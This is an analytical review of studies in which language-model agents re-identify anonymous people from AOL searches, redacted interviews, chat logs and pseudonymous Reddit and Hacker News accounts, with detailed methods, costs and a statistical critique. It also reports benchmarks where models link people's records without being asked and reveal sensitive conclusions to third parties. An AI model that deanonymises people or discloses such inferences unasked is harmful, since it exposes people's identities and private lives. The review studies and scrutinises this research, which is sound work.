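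Ko and colleagues began their rerun with search histories that had more than 200 searches and some clue to location. They put the number of these histories at about 1.6 million, which cannot be a count of people and may be a count of searches. Even if each of the file's 36 million lines were a separate search, at most about 182,000 users could have made more than 200.

A language model then removed histories in which users had identified themselves, for example by searching for their own name or pasting in a CV. It excluded any history containing a full name that could plausibly be the searcher's, unless the name belonged to a celebrity. Arnold's history, which included searches for several Arnolds, might well have been excluded, so in that respect the agent had a harder task than the reporters. The researchers selected 40 of the remaining histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places,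 jobs, institutions or unusual interests.

An agent built on Google's Gemini model received a history and could search the web for the person behind it. The researchers counted a case only if the agent proposed a specific person and they could corroborate the match themselves from public evidence. They corroborated 10. Some of these users had searched for things connected with their own businesses, such as a web domain or a licence, that also appear in public registers. Others had combined a specialised profession with local institutions and particular venues, or had mentioned a distinctive project title or competition. (The same paper describes a few identifications from interviews and chatbot logs.)

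The agent's success rate of 10 out of 40 can't be generalized to all AOL users, because the researchers chose these 40 for their rich clues. Everyone in the sample also made more than 200 searches in the three months, while the average user in the file made about 32. Nobody knows how many of the other 30 an ideal searcher could have identified, and Ko and colleagues do not report how many wrong names the agent proposed. The evidence for the 10 identifications is also weaker than for Arnold's, which she confirmed.

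The age of the data could have made the agent's task harder or easier. Many web pages from 2006 have disappeared, which makes people harder to find. But the search histories have been online ever since, and programmers set up sites for browsing them within days of the release. If somebody had already discussed a user's identity online, the agent might have found that discussion. Ko and colleagues do not mention blocking such pages. Wen and Li, by contrast, found the people for their synthetic interviews on a Reddit forum and removed that forum from the agents' search results.

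Even with these doubts, 10 people is a lot for one small study. Days after the release, AOL's spokesman knew of no user except Arnold who had been identified, though several bloggers claimed to have found others. Many users may have stayed anonymous mainly because nobody had the patience to read hundreds of their searches and follow the clues.

### Linking people when nobody asked

In both reruns, the researchers told the agent to find a match. They also built a benchmark called InferLink to test whether agents link people's records while working on a different task.

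Each test consists of two invented tables, one with identified people and one with anonymous records. Each table has ten records, and exactly one person is in both. The tables share five columns, of which three are broad, such as product category, and two are distinctive, such as how often a customer asks for refunds. Each table also has four columns of its own. The shared columns describe personal traits and habits in a third of the tests, times and places (such as when someone entered a restricted area) in another third, and a mix of the two in the rest.

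The agent gets one of three requests about the same pair of tables. The first is an ordinary one, such as finding out whether customers who are active in product reviews also spend more over time. The second is to find out whether any customers appear in both tables, and the third is to find a specified customer's record in the anonymous table. With 20 pairs of tables for each kind of clue, each model received each request 60 times. The results table shows how often the agent identified the shared person at any point in the conversation. The third model, o4-mini, is an older, smaller OpenAI model.

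| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a specified person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

GPT-5 found the shared person in 85 percent of cases when asked, so its low figure in the first row does not reflect a lack of ability. It usually did not mention a match that nobody had requested. Ko and colleagues describe unrequested linking as a by-product of helpfulness. Claude fits this description, because it also completed the largest share of ordinary tasks (97 percent). The other two models do not, because o4-mini completed fewer tasks than GPT-5 (82 percent compared with 87 percent) but linked people three times as often.

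The ordinary requests also push agents towards linking. Ko and colleagues designed them so that neither table is enough by itself and the answer needs columns that only one of the tables has. If reviews are in one table and spending in the other, the obvious way to relate them is to look for customers who are in both. GPT-5's results show that an agent can usually complete such a task without pointing out the shared person. Claude's 77 percent applies only to work that combines an identified table with an anonymous one, a small part of what people ask agents to do.

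The agents seldom refused requests that were openly about finding someone. The main exception was GPT-5 when the clues were about times and places. It never refused when asked to find anyone who was in both tables, but when the user specified a person, it refused in 5 of 20 cases and its successes fell from 18 to 13. Ko and colleagues suspect this is because tracking a particular person's movements more closely resembles surveillance. Adding a privacy instruction made linking much rarer for all three models but also made them somewhat less useful.

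### From ten rows to real data

A match is much easier to find among ten records than in a real customer database. If one customer in 5,000 shares the target's refund habits and pattern of visits, the target is almost certain to be the only person who fits in a table of ten, but a table of 100,000 would contain about 20 others. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that InferLink has no near-duplicates of this kind. One person is also always in both tables, so InferLink does not measure how often an agent would link the records of two different people when there is no true match.

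InferLink's success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well agents would link people in large databases. The tendency to link people without being asked may carry over better, though it could become weaker or stronger. An agent can easily see the matching record in a table of ten, but in a large table it has to write a program to find it, and may not do so unasked. On the other hand, an agent that routinely joins two tables on their shared columns could link thousands of people in one step. The Netflix rerun shows that agents can match records in a pool of 1,000 when told to, but matching was their only task, so it doesn't show whether linking without being asked would be more or less common at that scale.

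Newer models showed a related tendency in a larger benchmark. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,000 invented office and personal tasks that required information from two to five sources. In one illustration, an assistant preparing an employee's expense report finds a restaurant bill, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a web search about non-compete clauses. It then writes in the report, which goes to the employee's manager, that the employee may be looking for another job. No single source reveals this. On average, the models completed 98.0 percent of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 percent.

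These agents were told whose data they were handling, so the benchmark measures what they reveal about that person and doesn't test whether they can identify someone unknown. Qiao and colleagues also designed every task so that the sources needed to complete it together supported a sensitive conclusion. They do not estimate how often that happens in real use.

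## Matching accounts across platforms when the answers are known

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues published three experiments in which language models searched between about 10,000 and 89,000 real accounts for the one that belonged to a given person. InferLink's tables had ten rows and five shared columns, but these accounts consisted of ordinary posts, with no columns to match on. The researchers knew the right answer for every target, so they could measure precision and recall, which nobody can do for the AOL users.

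### Two ways to get known answers

Testing a method for matching accounts requires pairs known to belong to the same person, and people who take their pseudonym seriously don't publish such pairs. Lermen and colleagues got around this in two ways. They found Hacker News users whose public bios linked to their LinkedIn pages, where people list their careers under their real names. A language model then removed the link and other direct identifiers to make the Hacker News account look pseudonymous. For Reddit, the researchers split each person's history into two parts and treated them as separate accounts, dividing the history by forum in one dataset and by date in the other.

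Both ways probably make the task too easy. Someone who links a forum account to their CV is not hiding, and has less reason than most to be careful in their posts. The cleaning rules also left in the bio and the names of institutions. A truly pseudonymous user would be unlikely to write a bio that summarises their career. If few of the other 88,000 accounts describe a career in such detail, the pool the target has to stand out from is smaller than it looks.

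The two halves of a Reddit history come from one person posting under one name, who has no reason to behave differently in each. People who open a second account often want to keep a subject or an opinion separate from the first, and the 2012 study of writing style had already found separate blogs by one owner harder to match. A reader of Lermen and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong raised a similar objection to both methods, noting that none of these users were actively trying to stay anonymous.

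Wen and Li's synthetic interviews offer a third way to test re-identification when the answers are known. They avoid exposing anyone who wanted to be anonymous, but their realism depends on the model that wrote them, so Wen and Li tested whether people could tell the synthetic interviews from real ones.

### The four stages

Lermen and colleagues modelled their method on the Netflix attack and divided it into four stages:

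| Stage | Netflix attack | Language-model version |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Unnecessary, since the data were already a table | A model condenses each account's posts into a short profile |
| Search | Score every record by its weighted agreement with the known facts | Find the accounts whose profiles are most similar in meaning |
| Reason | None, since only the top-scoring record counts | A model reads a shortlist and picks one account |
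| Calibrate | Guess only if the best score is far enough ahead of the second | Guess only if the proposed match ranks high enough in confidence |

For copperfinch, the first stage might produce "electrician, town in northern England, restores valve radios". The second stage converts this profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Comparing two lists takes very little computation, so a program can search a whole forum this way. It can also match "valve radio" with the American term "tube radio", which comparing exact values would miss.

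Searching by similarity of meaning finds accounts that resemble the target's, but many of them belong to other people. In the Reddit histories split by date, the most similar account was the right one for only about 60 percent of targets, but the right one was in the top 15 for about 80 percent. The reasoning stage is meant to identify the right account when it is on the shortlist but not ranked first. It can weigh details against each other and reject a candidate who fits in general but contradicts the target on one point, such as having grown up in another country. Because this takes a lot of compute, it runs only on the shortlist. In two of the experiments, a second model call checked the chosen pair.

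The researchers measured confidence in two ways. In the experiments with Hacker News and film forums, the model reported its confidence in each match. In the experiment with histories split by date, a smaller model compared two proposed matches at a time and judged which was more plausible. It did this for 15 rounds, pairing matches that had done about equally well so far, and the results were used to rank all the matches. This ranking needs a large batch of targets, so a stalker with one victim could not use it.

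### From a named person to a Hacker News account

The first experiment started with a known person and looked for their account, as an employer or a stalker might do if they knew somebody's career and wanted to read what that person writes under a pseudonym. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 active Hacker News accounts, which contained a true match for every profile.

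| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99 percent precision, the full method found about 445 of the 987 people and made about four wrong guesses. The adapted Netflix attack found one person. Letting the model reason for longer made no difference at 90 percent precision but helped at 99 percent, presumably because extra checking mainly removes confident mistakes.

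The cut-off at 99 percent precision depends on only four mistakes, so one or two more among the surest guesses would have forced the attacker to stop much earlier. The paper's analysis of pool sizes illustrates this, giving a recall of 33.0 percent at that precision for the full pool instead of 45.1 percent, although the setup appears to be the same. The confidence interval the researchers report for the higher figure, 42.1 to 48.2 percent, leaves out this uncertainty because it treats the cut-off as fixed. At 90 percent precision, where the cut-off depends on about 60 mistakes, the two analyses nearly agree, at 54.2 and 55.2 percent. "Between a third and a half" is a safer summary of recall at 99 percent precision than 45.1 percent.

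Lermen and colleagues accept that their datasets may overstate recall, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be the same for ordinary accounts, so a guess is likely to be correct in any setting. That doesn't follow, because precision is the share of guesses that are right, and it falls when right guesses become rarer, even if wrong ones don't become more common. In this experiment, about 0.4 percent of targets received a wrong guess. At that rate, precision would still be about 92 percent if recall among careful users were a tenth as high, and about 53 percent if it were a hundredth as high. Both figures assume that every target still has an account in the pool.

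### Film discussions on Reddit

The second dataset most closely resembles the original comparison of Netflix with IMDb. It contains 9,781 Reddit users who in 2024 discussed films both in r/movies, the site's largest film forum, and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as a forum for horror films. Each user's posts in r/movies served as one account, and their posts in the smaller forums served as the other. A language model turned the posts into film reviews with a title, a date and a rating, usually estimating the rating from the tone. The profiles contained only these reviews.

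Overall, the method identified 8.5 percent of users at 90 percent precision and 2.8 percent at 99 percent, where the adapted Netflix attack identified nobody. The number of films that a user had mentioned on both sides made a large difference:

| Films in common | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
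| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The correct identifications in the four groups add up to the overall total, which suggests that the researchers applied one confidence cut-off to everybody. If so, 90 percent is the precision for all guesses together, and guesses about people with only one film in common may have been less precise.

Shared films probably explain only part of the increase, because people who have discussed ten of the same films in both places also tend to write more, and each review gives the model more opinions to compare. The dataset also leaves out everyone who had not discussed any of the same films in both places. These people would be hard to identify from film taste alone, so recall among all users active in both places would be lower than 8.5 percent.

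In the Netflix simulations, eight ratings with approximate dates singled out 99 percent of records in a file almost fifty times the size of this pool. Ten films identified a much smaller share of users here because the information about each film was much worse. A Netflix record holds the exact star rating a subscriber gave, while a Reddit user may praise a film in one forum in March and mention it in passing in another in October. The low recall shows that a few facts are not enough to identify someone unless they appear in both sources and still match.

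### Histories split by date

In the third dataset, the two accounts are the earlier and later parts of one Reddit history, separated by a year so that they don't discuss the same news or temporary circumstances. The researchers tried to find the later parts of 5,000 users' histories among 10,000 candidates, 5,000 of which belonged to other people.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
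|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Search only | 38.3% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Search and reasoning | 47.8% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
| Search, reasoning and ranking of matches | 67.3% | 47.6% | 38.4% |

The paper's main text gives the share of users correctly matched at 99 percent precision as a third, and its appendix gives the more exact figure of 38.4 percent. That is about 1,900 correct matches and 19 wrong ones. Those 19 errors are a firmer basis for estimating precision than the four in the Hacker News experiment.

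Ranking the matches against each other helped more here than the reasoning stage did, but on the film reviews the same technique cut recall at 90 percent precision from 8.7 to 3.6 percent. There the smaller model was re-ranking matches that a stronger one had already judged, so the drop may be due more to the smaller model than to the technique.

Every user in this experiment had been active for at least three years and had at least 100 comments on each side of the gap. The experiment therefore did not test the LessWrong summary's claim that language models can infer where someone lives and what they do "from a handful of comments", though that may be true of some people. The model that filtered the comments was also given the forum each one came from, so a trivial remark in a forum for a particular city or illness could still reveal a fact about the writer.

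Many of these posts may have been in the models' training data. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. They argue that memorisation can't explain everything, because more reasoning improved the results. That is weak evidence, because Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning also helps a model recognise writers it has only partly memorised. A better argument is that the models had to match two short profiles without usernames, and a vague memory of someone's account is of limited use for that task. Memorisation might still help if a model recognised the user while summarising one half of the history and added something it had memorised from the other half.

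### Where the 68 percent comes from

The paper's abstract reports "up to 68% recall at 90% precision". This figure most likely comes from the histories split by date, for which the appendix gives 67.3 percent. An abstract of the paper that Lermen and colleagues submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 mentions the Hacker News and film experiments but neither the split by date nor the 68 percent, which points the same way. The only exact match is a result of 68.3 percent for Hacker News, but that was in a pool cut down to 1,000 accounts. (The 67 percent recall of the same authors' web-searching agent comes from a separate experiment without a fixed pool.)

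Either way, the figure does not apply to finding someone's account among all active users of another platform, where recall at 90 percent precision was about 55 percent.

### Whether the comparison with the Netflix attack was fair

The adapted Netflix attack scored close to zero in all three experiments, and the abstract contrasts the 68 percent with "near 0% for the best non-LLM method". The rerun by Ko and colleagues confirmed that the classic method works very well on real ratings. Much of the reason it scored near zero here is the input it received.

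For Hacker News, each person was represented by yes-or-no answers to 332 questions about programming languages, cities, companies, schools, job roles and seniority. That is too few questions to cover most small companies or towns, which are the details that identify people best. Singling out one account in 89,000 takes 16.4 bits of information, and knowing that someone writes Python and works for Google provides only a fraction of that. The Netflix formula worked well partly because it used star ratings and dates, which these answers don't include.

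Even so, the method's first choice was correct for 5.1 percent of the LinkedIn profiles, about 4,500 times the rate of random guessing. But it could almost never separate its correct choices from its wrong ones, so it correctly identified only one person at high precision. "Near zero" therefore accurately describes its value to a cautious attacker.

For the histories split by date, the method used only the list of forums each person had posted in. This is reasonable if an attacker without a language model has to work from a table. But a person's forums can change a great deal over a year, and the language models could read hundreds of comments.

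The film experiment was the fairest of the three. According to Lermen and colleagues, both methods used the same titles, estimated ratings and dates, and differed only in how they matched them. But their illustration of the reasoning stage shows a model comparing remarks about an actor and a rooftop scene, which the formula could not use. The language models' advantage therefore came partly from better matching and partly from using more of the text.

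A more serious gap is that the comparison includes no older method designed for text. All three baselines are versions of the Netflix attack, so "the best non-LLM method" is only the best of one family. The writing-style software of 2012 had a recall of about 10 percent at over 80 percent precision. Its task was different, since both samples came from the same blog, but the result makes it unlikely that zero is the best an attacker could do without a language model. The researchers could also have tried counting short sequences of letters, another old technique, on the same accounts.

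The comparison between stages is better evidence because each stage worked on the same profiles. Adding the reasoning stage, which reads a shortlist, to the search raised recall at 99 percent precision from 4.4 to 45.1 percent in the Hacker News experiment, but only from 16.0 to 20.3 percent for the histories split by date.

### Larger pools

To see how the method copes with more candidates, Lermen and colleagues repeated the Hacker News search in smaller pools and fitted a line to the results. These are the recall figures at 90 percent precision, of which the last two rows are extrapolations:

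| Accounts in the pool | Search only | Search and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 12.1% | 45.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 0% | 27.4% |

The line for search and reasoning is

$$\text{Recall (in percent)} = 98.35 - 8.88\,\log_{10} N$$

where *N* is the number of accounts, so each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points. For the Reddit histories split by date, a similar line through pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 gives about 35 percent for a million accounts, at 90 percent precision. Recall falls faster there, by about 16 points for each tenfold increase.

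Up to 89,000 accounts, a larger forum gave its users little extra protection. The method's performance fell by only 13 points when the number of accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000. Many of the people it identified must have been distinctive enough that adding tens of thousands of strangers didn't hide them.

The figures for a million accounts and above are less certain. The researchers call their Reddit estimate coarse and advise allowing large margins of error. No theory requires the decline to follow a straight line, and the scaling law of Rocher and colleagues describes a curve. The decline already steepens in the search stage, which lost 7 points between 1,000 and 10,000 accounts and nearly 14 between 10,000 and 89,000. The reasoning stage can pick only from the search's shortlist, and in a pool a hundred times larger, a hundred times as many strangers compete for the same number of places.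 This problem can't arise in the smallest pools, because a shortlist of 100 includes everybody in a pool of 100. An attacker could lengthen the shortlist, but that would require more reasoning.

The error could also go the other way, because Hacker News users resemble one another and many of them are programmers. A million accounts from a general forum would include many people who are easy to tell apart from a given software engineer. The extrapolation to one million accounts may be roughly right, since that is only about eleven times the largest pool tested. The extrapolation to 100 million goes to more than a thousand times that pool. The LessWrong summary relies on this kind of reasoning when it states that "with sufficient compute" the methods would already work on entire platforms.

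### When most targets have no match

In the results so far, every target had an account in the pool. Real attackers rarely know whether their targets do. LinkedIn has more than a billion members and Hacker News about 89,000 active users, so at most about one LinkedIn member in 11,000 is active on Hacker News. An attacker who looked only at software engineers would have better odds, but most targets would still have no match.

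Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this case. Let π be the match prior, the share of targets who have a match in the pool, and *R* the recall. The false-match rate *M* is the share of targets with a match for whom the attacker names the wrong account. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker names any account at all. Then

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+\pi M+(1-\pi)F}$$

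Suppose that recall is 30 percent, the false-match rate is 1 percent and the false-alarm rate is only 0.1 percent. For a million targets, the results are:

| Targets with a match | Right guesses | Wrong guesses for people with a match | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 100 | 990 | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 1,000 | 3% |

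False alarms far outnumber the right guesses in the last row because there are 9,999 chances of a false alarm for every chance of a right guess.

The Hacker News experiment did not measure how often the method would name an account for someone who had none, because every target had a match. At the strictest setting, the method guessed wrong for about 0.4 percent of targets. If it also named an account for 0.4 percent of people without one, precision would fall from 99 percent to about 53 percent when 1 in 100 targets has a match, and to about 1 percent when 1 in 11,000 does. The actual rate of false matches for people without an account could be higher, because there is no correct account to outrank similar ones.

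Similarity in the search stage is a poor guide to whether the right account is in the pool. The researchers took 5,000 Reddit users with a match in the pool and 5,000 without, and ranked them all by how similar each was to their best candidate. The ranking separated the two groups barely better than chance, because a pool of 10,000 usually contains someone quite like the target, whether or not it contains the target.

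### The claim of 9 percent recall

Lermen and colleagues nevertheless report that their attack has a recall of at least 9 percent at 90 percent precision even if only one target in 10,000 has a match. They call the trend surprising. If the result holds, an attacker could run the method on almost anyone and trust the few names it returned. They calculated the figure with the formula, using the three rates measured on the same 10,000 Reddit users, half of whom had no match.

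Out of a million targets, 100 would have a match, and at 9 percent recall the attacker would find nine of them. For 90 percent precision, the attacker could make only one wrong guess, a false-alarm rate of about one in a million. A sample of 5,000 people is too small to measure a rate that low, since a single false alarm would have meant a rate of 1 in 5,000, or 200 in a million. The reported figure must therefore use a cut-off at which none of the 5,000 triggered a guess, with the false-alarm rate entered as zero. When *F* is zero, π cancels out of the formula, which explains the surprising trend that recall stops falling as matches become rarer.

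The false-alarm rate could be above zero even though there were no false alarms among 5,000 people. If the true rate were 0.06 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none. At that rate, about 600 false alarms would accompany the nine right guesses, and precision would be about 1.5 percent. A mid-range estimate raises precision only to about 4 percent. If the cut-off lies just above the most convincing of the 5,000 unmatched targets, another unmatched target has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being more convincing, which would produce about 200 false alarms.

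The paper's appendix derives the formula correctly and repeats the analysis for 99 percent precision, but it uses the same 5,000 unmatched users, so the gap remains. The researchers acknowledge that their results vary a great deal when the prior is small. Partly for this reason, they left the ranking of matches out of the test, so they did not measure a false-alarm rate for the version of the attack with 67 percent recall.

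The claim could still be true, but proving it would require testing about three million unmatched targets without a false alarm. With 5,000 such targets, the evidence supports 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision only if at least about 6 percent of all targets have a match. An attacker can sometimes reach that share by choosing targets carefully, for example by looking for members of a local radio club on the one forum where such people meet.

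### Evidence from other researchers

No outside group appears to have repeated the three experiments. Lermen and colleagues released neither their matching code nor the processed datasets, because both could help someone attack real accounts. The choice is defensible, but others would have to rebuild the data to check the results.

The closest thing to an independent test uses chatbot conversations. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, imagine a company that knows some users by name and receives other conversations through a service that hides who sent them. They used embeddings to match the anonymous conversations to earlier ones, and included people who had no earlier conversations in the data. In WildChat, a large collection of everyday chatbot use, the attack linked at least one conversation to the right person for up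 to about 10 percent of users with earlier conversations, at a cut-off that allowed false alarms for 10 percent of users without them. Even if half of all users had earlier conversations in the data, at most half of the users the attack named would be named correctly. If only 1 in 100 did, about 1 percent would be.

The attack did much better on developers' conversations with coding agents. It found 50 to 75 percent of these users at the same false-alarm rate, but there were only about 30 to find. Pham and colleagues also found that older data made matching harder and that more data didn't always help, because it added candidates as well as evidence.

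Two of the WildChat results bear on the open questions about the Reddit and Hacker News experiments. First, a simple statistical model based on counts of four-letter sequences sometimes matched or slightly outperformed embeddings, which supports the suspicion that an older text method would have been a stronger baseline. Second, having a language model re-rank the candidates did not improve the results in preliminary trials, whereas reasoning was the stage that helped most with Hacker News. The texts may explain this difference, since a typical WildChat conversation contains 45 words from the user, mostly a request for help with a task, so a model has little about the user's life to reason about.

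False alarms were also common in a small test with location data. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) describes an agent that tried to name the people behind 43 movement traces. According to a manual check, 16 of these people were impossible to identify. The agent correctly named no one in 14 of those cases but wrongly named someone in the other two, a false-alarm rate of 12.5 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 2 to 38 percent, but even 2 percent would severely reduce precision if most targets had no match.

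A real attacker also has to choose the cut-off without knowing the answers, while Lermen and colleagues could use the known answers to find the recall at 99 percent precision afterwards. Work on ordinary record linkage suggests that this difference often reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), a matching method built on language models scored on average only 1.5 points lower, on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall, with a fixed cut-off than with one tuned on labelled examples. It beat two established statistical programs with their own untuned cut-offs on every benchmark except a set of North Carolina voter records in which one query in five had no true match.

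## Identifying and profiling people on the open web

A program can compare the target with every candidate in a fixed pool, but an agent on the open web has to find the candidates first. An agent trying to identify copperfinch might find a radio club's newsletter, pick out the members who live near the town, and check whether any of them is an electrician. If one is, it could read more about that person and compare what it finds with posts it has not used yet, such as one about a child's age.

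This last step gives the agent an advantage over a program that matches two profiles using only their text, because when the agent can't decide between two people, it can look for a fact that separates them.

The disadvantage is that the agent sees only the people it finds. Narayanan and Shmatikov scored every record in the Netflix dataset, so they could measure how far the best match was ahead of the second best. Suppose two electricians in copperfinch's town restore radios, but only one of them appears on a web page that mentions this hobby. The agent finds one person who fits every detail. If the two men are equally likely to have written the posts, the agent picks the wrong one half the time, and nothing on the web reveals the second candidate. Barth-Jones's objection to the Weld case also applies here, since the web is an even less complete register of the population than a voter list.

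### Hacker News and Reddit users

Lermen and colleagues tested their web-searching agent on 338 Hacker News users whose public bios linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's comments and submissions as a profile containing stated and inferred facts about their career, background and interests. The agent received this profile without names, handles or other unique identifiers.

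The agent identified 67 percent of the users at 90 percent precision (confidence interval 86 to 93 percent). Each profile cost between one and four dollars. At four dollars per profile, each correct identification cost about six dollars, including the money spent on failures.

In the same team's fixed-pool experiment, recall at 90 percent precision was only about 55 percent, although the pool held just 89,000 accounts. The two results are not directly comparable, because the samples differed and the fixed-pool search started from the LinkedIn profile instead of the forum account. But they suggest that the size of the web is less of an obstacle than it seems. Once an agent has information about where someone works and what they work on, it can rule out nearly all of the web's billions of people and focus on the few who fit.

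Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the 338 users were much easier to identify than most people with pseudonymous accounts, because they were not trying to hide and the edited profiles still named institutions. Every user also had a LinkedIn page with a detailed public career history. The agent could even have found the answer directly, because each user's real Hacker News bio was still online and linked to that page. Removing handles and other unique details made the bio harder to find but could not rule it out.

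If users were more careful, the agent's precision would again fall along with its recall. If it correctly identified only a tenth as many targets but still named the wrong person for 7.4 percent of all targets, as it did here, more than half of its answers would be wrong.

The agent did worse on Reddit. Lermen and colleagues tested it on two smaller groups, academics and people who had posted about their careers, and report recall of 25 to 52 percent at a precision of 72 to 90 percent. Both groups write about their work, which is probably the subject an agent can most easily check against public pages. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the agent would identify someone who uses Reddit to discuss an illness or a football club.

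The agent's results are also harder to interpret than those from a fixed pool. Each test gives one pair of figures for precision and recall rather than a curve, so we can't tell how many correct names would remain if the attacker demanded 99 percent precision. It is unclear how much of the success is due to the language model and how much to the search engine. A search engine's index and ranking change constantly, so the same agent might do better or worse a year later.

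### Three studies of the same interviews

The Hacker News test imitated anonymity by editing public profiles. Researchers were also able to test an agent on interviews from which Anthropic had removed people's names before publication. In 125 of these interviews, scientists told an AI interviewer how they used AI in their research. The redacted transcripts still describe methods, equipment and the division of work within a project.

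Three groups tried to identify the scientists. Tianshi Li used language models with web search to match descriptions of projects to published papers. Lermen and colleagues used much the same agent as for Hacker News and tried to identify only scientists who had talked about their past research. Ko and colleagues used an agent built on Google's Gemini model. As with the AOL search histories, they report a count of confirmed identifications but no rate.

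| Study | Interviews tried | Identified | Proposed but judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 | 6 | – |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 9 | 2 |
| Ko and colleagues | – | 6 | – |

Lermen and colleagues write that their agent found 50 percent more matches than Li did, but it also tried to match more interviews. Its success rate per attempt was almost the same, at 27 percent against Li's 25 percent, and would have been lower than Li's with one fewer identification.

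Both rates apply only to interviews that looked promising. Nine of all 125 scientists is 7 percent, which is a minimum because nobody in that study searched for the other 92. That share is about twice the 3.4 percent that Wen and Li verified in Anthropic's full set of 1,250 interviews, most of which were with people in other occupations.

The same team's agent named 67 percent of the Hacker News users but only 27 percent of the interviewed scientists. The amount of text must explain part of the difference, since a forum account can contain years of comments and an interview is one conversation. Refusals may explain another part, though they protect an interviewee only from that agent. The agent gave no name for 22 of the 33 scientists, and Lermen and colleagues do not separate the cases where it found nobody from those where it declined to look.

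### Why nobody knows the true rate

There is no public list of participants, so Lermen and colleagues had to judge each proposed name themselves, by comparing the transcript with the academic profile of the person the agent had named. They found contradictions in two of 11 cases, which gives a precision of 82 percent. With so few cases, chance alone would allow anything from about 52 to 95 percent.

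The bigger problem is that a match can be wrong even when nothing contradicts it. Suppose an interviewee describes an unusual analysis, and the agent finds a paper with five authors that reports it. The agent picks the first author because the interviewee seems to have done most of the work, and a human judge finds nothing in the transcript that conflicts with that person's career. But the interviewee could be the second author, who may have shared the work and have a very similar career. The judge relies on the same evidence as the agent, so is likely to miss the mistake. Ko and colleagues reduced this risk by counting a case only if several clues in the transcript and outside evidence supported the name, but they also had no confirmed identities to check their matches against.

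As in Wen and Li's search, nobody can count the missed identifications. It is also unclear from the three results how many different people the agents found. Ko and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether their six scientists are the same as Li's six, because neither study discloses names. If every match is right, the three studies together identified between nine and 21 scientists.

Comparing the lists in confidence would give the first estimate of how many people such searches miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times. If two groups searched the same interviews, found six and nine people, and had three in common, the same method would give an estimate of 6 × 9 / 3 = 18 identifiable scientists. This would probably be too low, because both agents would find the easiest people first. Wrong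 matches would also distort the estimate.

### Why scientists are easy to find

Scientists regularly publish detailed descriptions of their work under their own names, so an interviewee who explains a project often repeats, in less formal words, what a paper's abstract already contains. In one case that Ko and colleagues describe, the interviewee mentioned a distinctive analysis and the release of a reference resource, which led the agent to matching abstracts. In another, the interviewee's research philosophy appeared in nearly the same words on a public profile.

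Finding the interviewee's paper provides most of the information needed to identify them. If there are ten million researchers, identifying one takes 23.3 bits. Finding a paper with five authors leaves only 2.3 bits. The interviewee's role in the project may provide the rest. Ko and colleagues' agent used such clues, together with project timelines, to rule out people who worked on the right topic but in the wrong position.

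Redaction can't easily prevent this. Anthropic removed names, supervisors and publication titles, but a scientist can hardly explain how AI helps with an experiment without describing the experiment. The risk can also grow after a transcript is published, because if the interviewee was describing work in progress, the paper that identifies the project may appear months later.

Copperfinch rewires houses and publishes nothing about it, so an agent would need less direct sources, such as trade registers or the radio club. The interview results are therefore a poor guide to how many electricians an agent could identify, but a better one for lawyers, artists and programmers, whose work is also public under their names.

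Ko and colleagues note that a match links informal remarks about AI tools to a specific researcher. This could be harmful even though the interviews are about work. For example, someone who admitted to letting a model write part of a paper may not want a journal editor to know.

### Chat logs and court rulings

Ko and colleagues also tested their agent on ChatGPT conversations. They started with 1,916 sessions from their own group, which had at most 12 potential users, and used a language model to select 30 that raised privacy concerns. The selection left out sessions mainly about debugging code or correcting grammar. The researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave the agent all 30 conversations together so that it could combine clues across them.

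The agent identified one person. Location and affiliation narrowed the search to a broad group. The person's role and research topic narrowed it to a particular field, and publications narrowed it to a few candidates. Comparing events mentioned in the chats with public career histories then left only one. Most of the other conversations supported only a rough description.

The agent made one identification from 30 conversations, but these came from at most 12 users, so it named at least one user in 12. However, that user was again a researcher with publications, and the 30 conversations were the most revealing 1.6 percent of the sessions.

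The name belonged to one of the 12 members of Ko and colleagues' group. A wrong guess among all the world's researchers would almost never land on one of those 12, so the agent had almost certainly found the right group. It is less clear that it had found the right member. The researchers did not know which sessions came from which user, and the agent could have combined clues from two colleagues' conversations into a profile that fitted one of them.

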